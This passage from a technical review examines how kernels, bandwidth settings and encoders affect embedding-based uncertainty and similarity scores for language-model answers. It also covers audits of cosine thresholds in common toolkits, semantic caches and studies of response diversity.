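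A company that only wants to send its most doubtful answers to a person for review can tolerate faulty groups, as long as the score ranks answers well under independent marking. Embeddings are attractive for this purpose because they take little computation. With 200 answers per question, Abdaljalil and colleagues found their method 60 times as fast as entailment clustering, although the speedup is smaller with ten.

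This is a good reason to use such scores, but the company cannot set a threshold from a ranking alone. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested 19 uncertainty methods under conditions closer to real use, with GPT-4o-mini marking the answers. They chose thresholds on one set of questions to catch a target share of wrong answers, then measured how far the actual share caught on TriviaQA was from the target.

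For semantic entropy with Llama-3-8B, the average miss was 3.5 percentage points when the thresholds also came from TriviaQA and 7.3 points when they came from math problems. The average miss rose from 4.2 to 19.1 points for a score based on the eigenvalues of a graph of similarities between answers. With GPT-4o-mini, semantic entropy did no worse when the thresholds came from math problems. None of the 19 methods groups sentence embeddings, but the best cut-offs for embedding groups also vary with the model and dataset, so they need the same check.

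The scores also ranked answers less well when Bakman and colleagues split long responses into claims and scored each one. Telling the model to be confident made many methods perform worse, though it affected methods based on agreement between answers less than most.

On TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B, a weighted combination of all 19 scores reached 0.82, compared with 0.78 for the best single score, on a scale where random rejection scores 0 and perfect rejection scores 1. Setting the weights required only 100 marked answers. An embedding score could be useful in such a combination even if it groups answers poorly, provided it adds information missing from measures that need less computation, such as answer length and word overlap.

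## Experiments that change the kernel

An uncertainty score depends on a model's answers, the encoder or entailment model that compares them, and the kernel that turns the comparisons into a score. To measure how much the kernel matters, an experiment has to change only the kernel. Few experiments do this, and many of the gains reported for new kernels coincide with other changes.

### Four kernels on the same embeddings

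Gruber and Buettner come closest to this design in their tests of kernel entropy, which is minus the average similarity between answers. They used six OPT models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters, which date from 2022 and are very weak by current standards. The models gave 10 answers to each TriviaQA question and 20 to each question from CoQA, a set of conversational questions. They counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was above 0.3.

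With an RBF kernel on e5-small-v2 embeddings, kernel entropy predicted wrong answers better than semantic entropy and four other baselines in almost every case. With the same answers and embeddings, cosine, RBF and polynomial kernels had nearly the same AUROC, while the Laplacian kernel often did worse.

Gruber and Buettner find it surprising that cosine had no advantage, since e5-small-v2 was trained with cosine similarity. But the polynomial and RBF kernels both put pairs of answers in the same order as cosine does. They can rank questions differently from cosine only if they are clearly curved over the range of cosine values that occur.

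E5 models give even unrelated sentences cosines of 0.6 or more, so their cosines fall in a narrow range. Between cosines of 0.8 and 1, an RBF kernel with γ = 1 is nearly a straight line. It rises from 0.67 to 1, and at 0.9 it is 0.82, where a straight line would give 0.84. Averaging a straight-line function of cosine ranks questions exactly as averaging cosine does, so the agreement between the kernels is expected. A much larger γ would bend the curve more and could change the ranking.

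Of the four kernels, only the Laplacian can change how pairs rank by similarity, and here that did not help. It did better in an experiment on generated speech, where the RBF kernel gave more erratic results. Each output in that experiment was a waveform, often with more than 100,000 numbers. The best kernel therefore depends on the vectors it compares.

### A kernel without an encoder

Gruber and Buettner also tried a sequence kernel, which compares the tokens of two answers directly. It counts the pairs of neighboring tokens that the answers share, then scales the count so that each answer has a similarity of 1 with itself. If every word is one token, "It is in Paris" has three pairs and "It is not in Paris" has four. They share two, so their similarity is 2/√(3 × 4), or 0.58. A one-token answer has no pairs, so the formula would divide zero by zero.

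The table compares the AUROC of this kernel with that of lexical similarity, the average word overlap between answers.

| Model | TriviaQA: sequence kernel | TriviaQA: lexical similarity | CoQA: sequence kernel | CoQA: lexical similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.520 | 0.582 | 0.593 | 0.535 |
| OPT-350M | 0.602 | 0.577 | 0.623 | 0.591 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.657 | 0.656 | 0.678 | 0.629 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.653 | 0.648 | 0.700 | 0.618 |
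| OPT-6.7B | 0.702 | 0.668 | 0.710 | 0.638 |
| OPT-13B | 0.692 | 0.644 | 0.700 | 0.641 |

The sequence kernel had the higher AUROC in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Gruber and Buettner call the improvement strong, which is fair for CoQA, where it averaged 0.06, but on TriviaQA it averaged only 0.01. Kernels on embeddings did better than the sequence kernel, even though the labels came from ROUGE-L and may have favored scores based on wording, so the encoder added useful information.

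### Five encoders with the same kernel

Gruber and Buettner also compared five encoders while keeping the RBF kernel. All five performed about equally well on CoQA, but two small MiniLM encoders did somewhat better than the others on TriviaQA. Gruber and Buettner suggest that this is because these two were trained on data that included TriviaQA questions. But so was a third encoder, all-mpnet-base-v2, which they do not list among the better ones.

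In the paper's experiments, switching between cosine, RBF and polynomial kernels made almost no difference in predicting wrong answers, while switching encoders made a small difference on one of the two datasets. These results only partly support the paper's conclusion that the encoder has substantially more influence than the kernel and that researchers should focus on the encoder. Encoders that perform very differently on controlled pairs can apparently predict wrong answers about equally well.

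### Kernels on entailment judgments

Nikitin and colleagues tested Kernel Language Entropy on a larger scale, using kernels built from entailment judgments instead of embeddings. They tested 12 models on five datasets, for 60 combinations. The models came from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with and without instruction tuning (training to follow users' requests). Each model gave ten full-sentence answers to each question, and Llama 3 8B Instruct judged whether a separate low-temperature answer was correct.

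The experiments compared methods mainly by win rate, the share of the 60 combinations of model and dataset in which one method outperforms another. By this measure, two versions of Kernel Language Entropy outperformed semantic entropy and the other baselines. One used the heat kernel, and the other averaged it with a kernel that represents semantic entropy. A win rate of 0.62, or 37 of 60, was enough to pass the significance test. But the test treats the combinations as independent, although all 12 models answered questions from the same five datasets, so it probably overstates how certain the result is.

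The table gives AUROCs for the two largest models.

| Dataset | Llama 2 70B Chat: semantic entropy | Llama: heat kernel | Llama: averaged kernel | Falcon 40B Instruct: semantic entropy | Falcon: heat kernel | Falcon: averaged kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Natural Questions | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| SQuAD | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
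| SVAMP | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The heat kernel improved on semantic entropy by an average of 0.09 for Llama and 0.04 for Falcon. But some or all of the gain could come from extra information, because the heat kernel also distinguishes neutral pairs from contradictory ones and semantic entropy does not.

Asking Llama whether its own answer is true, a method that uses no kernel, gave an average AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.79 for the heat kernel and 0.70 for semantic entropy.

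Nikitin and colleagues isolated the kernel's effect better by comparing versions of their own method. They replaced the heat kernel with the Matérn kernel, applied kernels to groups of equivalent answers instead of single answers, and combined kernels by adding or multiplying them. They also used the entailment model's probabilities as edge weights. Across 48 experiments, the heat kernel on single answers performed best overall, and every version outperformed semantic entropy. Using graded relations between answers therefore seems to matter more than the choice of kernel.

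The advantage was clear for instruction-tuned models but slight for the others. Semantic entropy uses the probabilities of the sampled answers, while the heat kernel does not. Nikitin and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes these probabilities less reliable, and they recommend including the probabilities when a model has not been instruction-tuned.

### Spectral Uncertainty

Walha and colleagues compared kernels on embeddings with both earlier methods, using newer models. Their method, Spectral Uncertainty (described earlier), used an RBF kernel on embeddings from all-mpnet-base-v2. For factual questions, GPT-4o reworded each question five ways, and the tested model answered each rewording ten times. An earlier method, input clarification ensembling, samples answers the same way but sorts them into groups. The other methods in the table used ten answers to the original question.

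| Method | TriviaQA: Phi-4 | TriviaQA: LLaMA 4 Maverick | Natural Questions: Phi-4 | Natural Questions: LLaMA 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.847 | 0.716 | 0.762 | 0.702 |
| Kernel Language Entropy | 0.862 | 0.720 | 0.828 | 0.716 |
| Kernel entropy | 0.859 | 0.739 | 0.777 | 0.706 |
| Input clarification ensembling | 0.895 | 0.828 | 0.819 | 0.749 |
| Spectral Uncertainty | 0.919 | 0.848 | 0.816 | 0.750 |

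Kernel Language Entropy beat semantic entropy in all four columns, though by less than 0.02 in three of them. Kernel entropy, which uses embeddings, also beat semantic entropy each time, by an average of 0.01.

Changing how the answers were sampled had a larger effect. Input clarification ensembling and semantic entropy both sort answers into groups, but input clarification ensembling averaged 0.07 higher. Replacing the groups with a kernel on embeddings then added only 0.01 on average. So most of Spectral Uncertainty's advantage over semantic entropy on factual questions probably comes from using 50 answers to varied wordings of the question.

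The kernel appears to matter more for detecting ambiguous questions. Walha and colleagues tested this on real questions from AmbigQA and synthetic instructions from AmbigInst. GPT-4o wrote up to ten possible readings of each input. The table shows how well the ambiguity scores separate ambiguous inputs from unambiguous ones, measured by AUROC.

| Model | AmbigQA: groups | AmbigQA: kernel, γ = 1 | AmbigInst: groups | AmbigInst: kernel, γ = 100 |
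|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.635 | 0.692 | 0.717 | 0.864 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0.595 | 0.604 | 0.697 | 0.860 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.614 | 0.623 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 0.563 | 0.599 | 0.672 | 0.741 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 0.653 | 0.648 | 0.705 | 0.762 |

Using the kernel instead of groups improved scores by an average of 0.02 on AmbigQA and 0.10 on AmbigInst. Walha and colleagues also tested whether their method beat those that use only the original question because it had more answers to work with. Using Phi-4 on AmbigQA, they gave those other methods 57 answers instead of 10. The score for semantic entropy rose from 0.533 to 0.550 and the score for kernel entropy from 0.484 to 0.565, both still well below their own method's 0.692. More answers alone do not explain the result on ambiguity. They did not repeat the test for wrong answers, where the extra samples may matter more.

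### What γ = 1 and γ = 100 count as different

The larger gains came on AmbigInst, the only dataset for which Walha and colleagues changed the bandwidth. They used γ = 100 because its answers lie closer together, and γ = 1 for every other dataset. About 60% of the distances between Phi-4's answers were below 0.4 on AmbigInst, while about the same share were below 1.0 on AmbigQA.

Nearly half of the AmbigInst tasks require the model to sort a list but don't specify how. Sorting alphabetically gives "Apple, Book, Pen", while sorting by word length gives "Pen, Book, Apple". The two answers contain the same words, so their embeddings are close, but the score has to detect the difference in order.

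The next table shows how γ affects two answers at each of these distances. The last two columns give the effective number of answers.

| γ | Cosine at which similarity is 0.5 | Distance 0.4 (cosine 0.92) | Distance 1.0 (cosine 0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 1.87 |
| 6.25 | 0.94 | 1.87 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If the two sorted lists were 0.4 apart, they would count as mostly the same with γ = 1 and as separate answers with γ = 100. But with γ = 100, almost any two answers with different wording also count as separate. That setting suits AmbigInst, where the prompt asks for short, precise answers and a model that sorts a list the same way twice will often write the same text.

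The compactness of the embeddings alone does not justify a γ as large as 100. A γ of 1/0.4², or 6.25, would give a distance of 0.4 the same similarity that γ = 1 gives a distance of 1.0. The chosen value is 16 times larger. It may work better because small edits to a list matter so much in these tasks, but that is a judgment about the tasks and cannot be inferred from the distances.

*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction*, from November 2026, computes the same kind of score with the same encoder but fixes γ at 1 for every dataset, including AmbigInst. Its AUROCs for detecting ambiguity were only 0.53 to 0.63. The smaller γ may have contributed to these low AUROCs, since it makes reordered lists look alike. Another possible explanation is that the models in this study had to write their own clarifications and are much smaller than GPT-4o. Computing the score with both values of γ on the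 same answers would separate the two explanations.

### When a score loses its content

If γ is too small for the distances between the embeddings, all the similarities are close to 1. The kernel matrix is then almost rank one, with a single eigenvalue making up nearly all of the eigenvalue sum, so the effective number of answers is close to 1 for every question. If γ is too large, the score counts distinct strings. Both problems are easy to miss because the program still produces a number for each question.

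A γ that suits one encoder may not suit another. Suppose a model gives ten answers that all mean different things. With an RBF kernel and γ = 1, the effective number of answers is 8.8 if the encoder gives every pair a cosine of 0.2, but only 3.5 if it gives every pair a cosine of 0.8.

*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction* tested four encoders on answers from Qwen3-8B, keeping the kernel and all cut-offs fixed. It grouped answers whose cosine similarity was at least 0.7 and used the entropy within each clarification to predict whether the reference answer was missing from the samples.

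| Encoder | TriviaQA: references found | TriviaQA: AUROC | AmbigQA: AUROC | PopQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 78.0% | 0.709 | 0.632 | 0.780 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 75.3% | 0.724 | 0.636 | 0.778 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 93.7% | 0.519 | 0.736 | 0.772 |
| e5-large-v2 | 100.0% | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

With e5-large-v2, the answers to each question all fell into one group, and every reference counted as found. One rule for finding a reference accepted any cosine above 0.4, which is lower than the cosines E5 encoders usually produce. There were no failures to predict, so the AUROC was undefined.

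The encoder therefore changed the labels as well as the score, so the AUROCs do not measure how much better one encoder is than another. Gruber and Buettner used labels that did not depend on the encoder and a score with no threshold, and they found little difference between encoders. Much of the damage in the newer test probably came from applying the same cut-offs to encoders with different ranges of cosines.

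Collapse can also affect scores that compare whole models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses the Vendi score to choose groups of five language models from 38. It represents each model by its scores against all 38. A group's Vendi score can range from 1 to 5, but it would be only 1.008 if every pair in the group had a kernel value of 0.999. A search through all 501,942 possible groups would still return a top 200, even if none of them had noticeably more variety than a single model.

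Tieman and Markou found that groups chosen for semantic variety agreed on the same wrong answer no less often when a compression-based measure of diversity was held fixed. This could mean that semantic variety does not prevent shared errors. It could also mean that the semantic scores were nearly constant, which would leave little variety to select for, so the range of the scores matters as much as their ranking. They repeated the pairwise analysis with two stronger encoders, which guards against a weak encoder but does not ensure that the kernel values for whole models are well spread out.

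### Rules for choosing a bandwidth

A common rule sets γ to one over the squared median distance between answers. A pair at the median distance then has a similarity of exp(−1), or 0.37. The rule therefore scores a typical pair as mostly different, which is wrong if the model usually gives the same answer in different words.

Applying the rule to each question separately can remove the difference a score should measure. If ten rewordings are all 0.1 apart and ten unrelated answers are all 1.0 apart, both sets get the same kernel matrix and the same effective number, 6.9. The rule also fails if eight of ten answers are exactly "Paris", because 28 of the 45 distances are then zero, which makes the median zero. Using one γ for a whole dataset avoids the first problem and usually the second, but γ then depends on how many easy questions the dataset contains.

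Another option is to divide γ by the number of coordinates, as Gruber and Buettner do for images, where distances tend to grow with the number of pixels. But embeddings of length one are never more than 2 apart, however many coordinates they have. With 384 coordinates, γ = 1/384 would give every pair a similarity of at least 0.989, so the kernel matrix would be almost rank one.

To use validation data, researchers try several values on questions whose answers they have already marked, then keep the value that best predicts errors. Nikitin and colleagues did this with 100 examples per dataset and found that their default settings worked about as well. Their edge weights always run from 0 to 2, so one default can suit many datasets, whereas distances between embeddings vary with the encoder. Choosing a value by validation also makes sense only if the goal is to predict errors.

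The entropy convergence plots of Nikitin and colleagues, described earlier, can be made without marked answers. However, they are based on artificial graphs instead of real answers. They can therefore rule out settings that make the entropy collapse, but they cannot show which of the remaining settings separates different meanings. Nikitin and colleagues suggest choosing among the remaining settings at random or from prior knowledge.

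A more direct way to count meanings is to collect sets of answers with a known number of meanings and choose the γ that gives the closest count. This assumes that answers to new questions are spaced in the same way, but in tests on controlled pairs the best cut-off changed with the wording. The count may be poor even when paraphrases are closer together than different answers. Suppose two paraphrases have a cosine of 0.9 and two different answers have a cosine of 0.6, so the correct effective numbers are 1 and 2. With γ = 0.1, the kernel gives 1.06 and 1.18. With γ = 1 it gives 1.36 and 1.80, and with γ = 5 it gives 1.87 and 2.00. A threshold anywhere between the two cosines would count both pairs correctly.

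## Audits of similarity thresholds in use

Developers build cosine similarity thresholds into software that grades answers, removes duplicates, reuses earlier answers and checks rewritten instructions. Because the software acts on the results, errors have consequences beyond distorting a research score.

### Thresholds in common software

LangChain and LlamaIndex are toolkits for building applications on language models. LangChain's *EmbeddingsRedundantFilter* removes documents that nearly repeat others. LlamaIndex's *Embedding Similarity Evaluator* grades a response by comparing its embedding with that of a reference answer. The table gives the thresholds for these two tools and for two other uses that Frias examined in the audit described earlier.

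| Decision | Cosine threshold |
|---|---|
| Is this document redundant? (LangChain) | 0.95 |
| Is this answer correct? (LlamaIndex) | 0.80 |
| Can a cache reuse this earlier answer? | 0.80 |
| Does this rewritten instruction still say the same thing? | 0.60 |

The first value comes from the project's documentation, and Frias read the answer grader's default from the installed package. Promptfoo, a tool for testing language model applications, has a similar pass-or-fail check and uses a threshold of 0.8 in its examples.

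These defaults do not change with the encoder. Users of the duplicate filter must supply an encoder, but the default stays at 0.95 whichever one they choose. The answer grader also does not use the question, so it cannot account for which details the question makes important.

Frias searched by keyword for checks that compare a cosine similarity with a fixed threshold and found 36 candidates. Frias opened 11 and confirmed that nine were such checks, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. The sample was not random, so it does not show how common these checks are.

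### Shipped thresholds on controlled pairs

Frias applied five thresholds found in the survey to the controlled corpus, using nine encoder configurations and two tasks. Across these 90 combinations, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525. A program that always answers "same" scores 0.5.

At its default threshold, the answer grader accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the encoder. It accepted right answers only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often. When two documents disagreed, the duplicate filter dropped one of them 20% to 90% of the time. These rates come from a corpus of deliberate reversals, so they do not predict how often the tools fail on ordinary text. The tools' own tests would not catch these errors, because none of the four test suites that Frias read included two texts with similar wording and opposite decisions.

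### A check that never fired

Frias also audited a check in a working system that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and gives a warning when their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. Frias tested the check on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning and 15 that preserved it.

| Type of rewrite | Warnings | Range of cosines |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the meaning | 0 of 56 | 0.832–0.9997 |
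| Preserved the meaning | 0 of 15 | 0.869–0.993 |

The check approved every rewrite in the test, so its approval gave no information about whether a rewrite kept the original meaning. For example, if one in ten of the rewrites changed the meaning, so did one in ten of the approved rewrites. The check might catch a rewrite about a completely different subject, but the test did not include any.

A higher threshold would produce warnings, but they would be unreliable because the two ranges of cosines overlap almost completely. Even when Frias chose the threshold using the test data, balanced accuracy was only 0.573 on one set of rewrites and 0.550 on the other.

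These results come from one system, tested on short instructions about software and medicine. They show that a similarity check can run in a working system without ever reaching its threshold. They don't give an error rate for grouping a model's answers to the same question, because those answers may differ from each other in ways the instructions don't.

### Attempts to repair the check

Frias tried three repairs on the same two sets of rewrites, one from the audit project and one from a separate writing session with no access to the project's texts or code.

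| Repair | Measure | Project's own set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better encoder | Balanced accuracy | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Word overlap as a second input | Balanced accuracy | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Entailment model | AUROC | 0.831 | 0.533 |

The better encoder, mxbai, did not beat chance on these sets, where word overlap was not matched. When overlap was matched, it was one of the two encoders that best separated reversals from paraphrases.

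The second repair adjusted for shared wording by combining the cosine with the Jaccard index in a logistic regression fitted on the controlled corpus. Frias predicted that it would reach 0.70 on the separately written set, but it did not.

The likely reason is that the two sets contain different styles of rewriting. In the project's own set, low overlap was a useful sign of a faithful rewrite, because faithful rewrites had Jaccard indices of 0.11 to 0.50, while rewrites that changed the meaning averaged about 0.65. In the other set, faithful rewrites ranged from 0.06 to 0.79. For example, one writer might restate "The Louvre is in Paris" as "France's capital has that museum", while another writes "The Louvre is located in Paris". A rule that counts shared wording against a rewrite would accept the first version but wrongly reject the second.

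Chance may account for part of the drop. The project's own set had only five faithful rewrites, so a different decision on one of them would change balanced accuracy by 0.10. The entailment model's result on new text is also uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.71). Even so, a team that tested the second repair only on its own texts would have seen a score of 0.750 and no sign that it might fail on other texts. The two sets came from separate sessions within one project, so the gap could be larger with different human authors.

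Frias found another pipeline that mapped unit-length embeddings into hyperbolic space, a curved geometry, and ranked pairs by their distance there. This change could not have helped, because all the embeddings end up equally far from the center, so the distance ranks pairs in the same order as cosine similarity, as an RBF kernel does.

### False matches in semantic caches

A semantic cache stores questions with their answers. When a new question is close enough to a stored one, the cache returns the stored answer instead of running the language model. It compares questions rather than answers, but it can make the same kind of mistake. "How do I pause my subscription" and "How do I cancel my subscription" have similar embeddings but need different answers.

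In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) simulated a cache on 60,000 chatbot prompts and 150,000 search queries. They counted a match as wrong if the benchmark put the two questions in different classes. The last column below shows wrong answers as a share of reused answers.

| Requests | Threshold | Answered from the cache | Wrong, out of all requests | Wrong, out of reused answers |
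|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot prompts | 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 11% |
| Chatbot prompts | 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 7% |
| Chatbot prompts | 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 7% |
| Search queries | 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% | 40% |
| Search queries | 0.97 | 28.1% | 4.7% | 17% |
| Search queries | 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.4% | 13% |

The threshold of 0.80 rejected almost nothing for chatbot prompts. Their embeddings came from e5-large-v2, which usually produces high cosines, so nearly every prompt had a stored neighbor above the threshold. The 11.4% is therefore close to the share of prompts whose nearest neighbor belonged to a different class. The search queries were embedded with another encoder, so the two datasets differ in encoder as well as in being chat or search.

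Raising the threshold for chatbot prompts from 0.97 to 0.99 halved the number of reused answers but did not lower the share that were wrong. Errors in the benchmark's labels may explain this. One annotator, who could not see the labels, checked a sample of matches with cosines of at least 0.97. Xin and Abouelseoud used these checks and a language model's classifications to estimate that 82% of the chatbot matches labeled wrong, and 88% of the search matches labeled wrong, were usable. Some of these pairs differed only in word order, such as "citi double cash credit card login" and "citi double cash login credit card". With this correction, wrong answers at 0.97 would fall to about 1% of all requests in both datasets.

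The annotator also checked matches with cosines between 0.80 and 0.97, where the labels were more accurate. For chatbot prompts, 12% of the matches labeled wrong were usable, and 4% of those labeled correct were not. For search queries, the figures were 40% and 12%. Correcting for both kinds of error lowers the estimated share of requests that get a wrong answer at a threshold of 0.80 to about 7% for chatbot prompts and 22% for search queries. These are rough estimates, since each error rate comes from only 25 matches, but they suggest that a lenient threshold does return many wrong answers.

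In the same simulation, learning a separate threshold for each stored question was much safer, with wrong answers on fewer than 1% of requests, but it saved little computation because it reused answers for fewer than 4%.

Tests on labeled pairs can also make an encoder look more useful than it is in a cache. Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, tested nine encoders on 74,265 pairs, 45% of them equivalent. The best encoder scored 0.833 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well it ranks the labeled pairs. They then had each encoder search all the stored texts for the nearest match. In this test, the same encoder's precision, averaged over every level of cache use, was 0.445.

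Even a perfect ranking could not score 1 on the second measure. If a share p of the questions has a valid match, precision is 1 until the cache has answered that share. After that, precision is p/c when the cache answers a share c of all questions. The average is

p + ∫ₚ¹ (p/c) dc = p(1 − ln p),

or about 0.81 for p = 0.45. Missing labels may explain part of the remaining gap. Baral and colleagues count a match as correct only if it is the question's labeled partner, so an equally good paraphrase elsewhere in the cache counts as an error.

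### Checking matches with a second model

*Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cache that uses a strict similarity threshold and has a language model review near misses in the background. If the model approves a match, the cache can use it for later requests. The main simulation uses the benchmark's own labels in place of the model's reviews, so it assumes that the labels are correct and that the model would always agree with them. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5's judgments matched the human labels on 99 of 100 near misses.

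That result is encouraging but may not hold for other models and data. Xin and Abouelseoud compared another language model's judgments with their annotator's on matches between 0.80 and 0.97. The two agreed on only 71% of them, even with the judgments reduced to two categories.

Xin and Abouelseoud also trained a small model that takes the new question and the stored answer together as input. Training on earlier requests raised its AUROC on later ones from 0.72 to 0.88 for chatbot prompts and from 0.60 to 0.71 for search queries. But on customer-support messages from one telecom company, training lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.68.

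They attribute this failure to a change in the share of usable matches, which rose from 1.0% in the training data to 5.2% in the test data. That cannot be the whole explanation, because AUROC does not depend on how common the positive cases are. The messages may have changed in other ways, or the training set may have contained too few usable matches (about 26 of 2,579 examples). The labels are also partly circular, because two support questions count as equivalent if the company's replies fall in the same group, and those groups are formed with a cosine threshold of 0.92.

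### Measuring the diversity of responses

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used cosine similarity to study whether language models repeat themselves. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and averaged the cosines between responses to the same request. The average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. They report similarities between 0.1 and 0.2 for randomly paired responses.

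Random pairs are a poor baseline because they usually answer different requests. Two responses to the same request share a topic and often a format, even if their ideas differ. According to the current version of the paper, the random pairs only give a sense of the scale and are not a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a closer comparison from the original responses of 43 models. For 15 of the requests, they had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each response from its text. Pairs that answered the same request with different ideas had a median cosine of 0.70, and 20% of them exceeded 0.8. When they separated ideas by clustering the embeddings instead, the median was 0.72 and 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. A cosine above 0.8 is therefore not enough to show that two responses express the same idea.

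The responses may still be repetitive. Jiang and colleagues report that 61.2% of pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. They also found two models that returned exactly the same motto for a social media page, and this evidence does not depend on an encoder. A human comparison is missing. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with people but left it out because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

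Counting clusters of embeddings does not solve the problem. Jiang and colleagues plotted responses to a request for a metaphor about time and saw two main clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues applied three clustering methods to 2,150 of the original responses to this request and found 42, 5 and 4 clusters. When they labeled the text instead, 90.2% of the responses compared time to a river, and only 3.3% used weaving.

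They also tested whether different prompts increase variety, using newer models and 12 topics. Asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés raised the effective rank of the embeddings from 43.7 to 120.2. Effective rank is calculated like the Vendi score, but from the embeddings' covariance matrix. The effective number of labeled ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, an increase that could be due to chance.

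The count of ideas may miss some of the new variety, because the labeling model could not classify 39% to 45% of the responses to the most effective prompts, compared with 20% for the original prompt. Among the responses it could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The prompts probably made the ideas more varied, but the near tripling of effective rank does not measure how much more.
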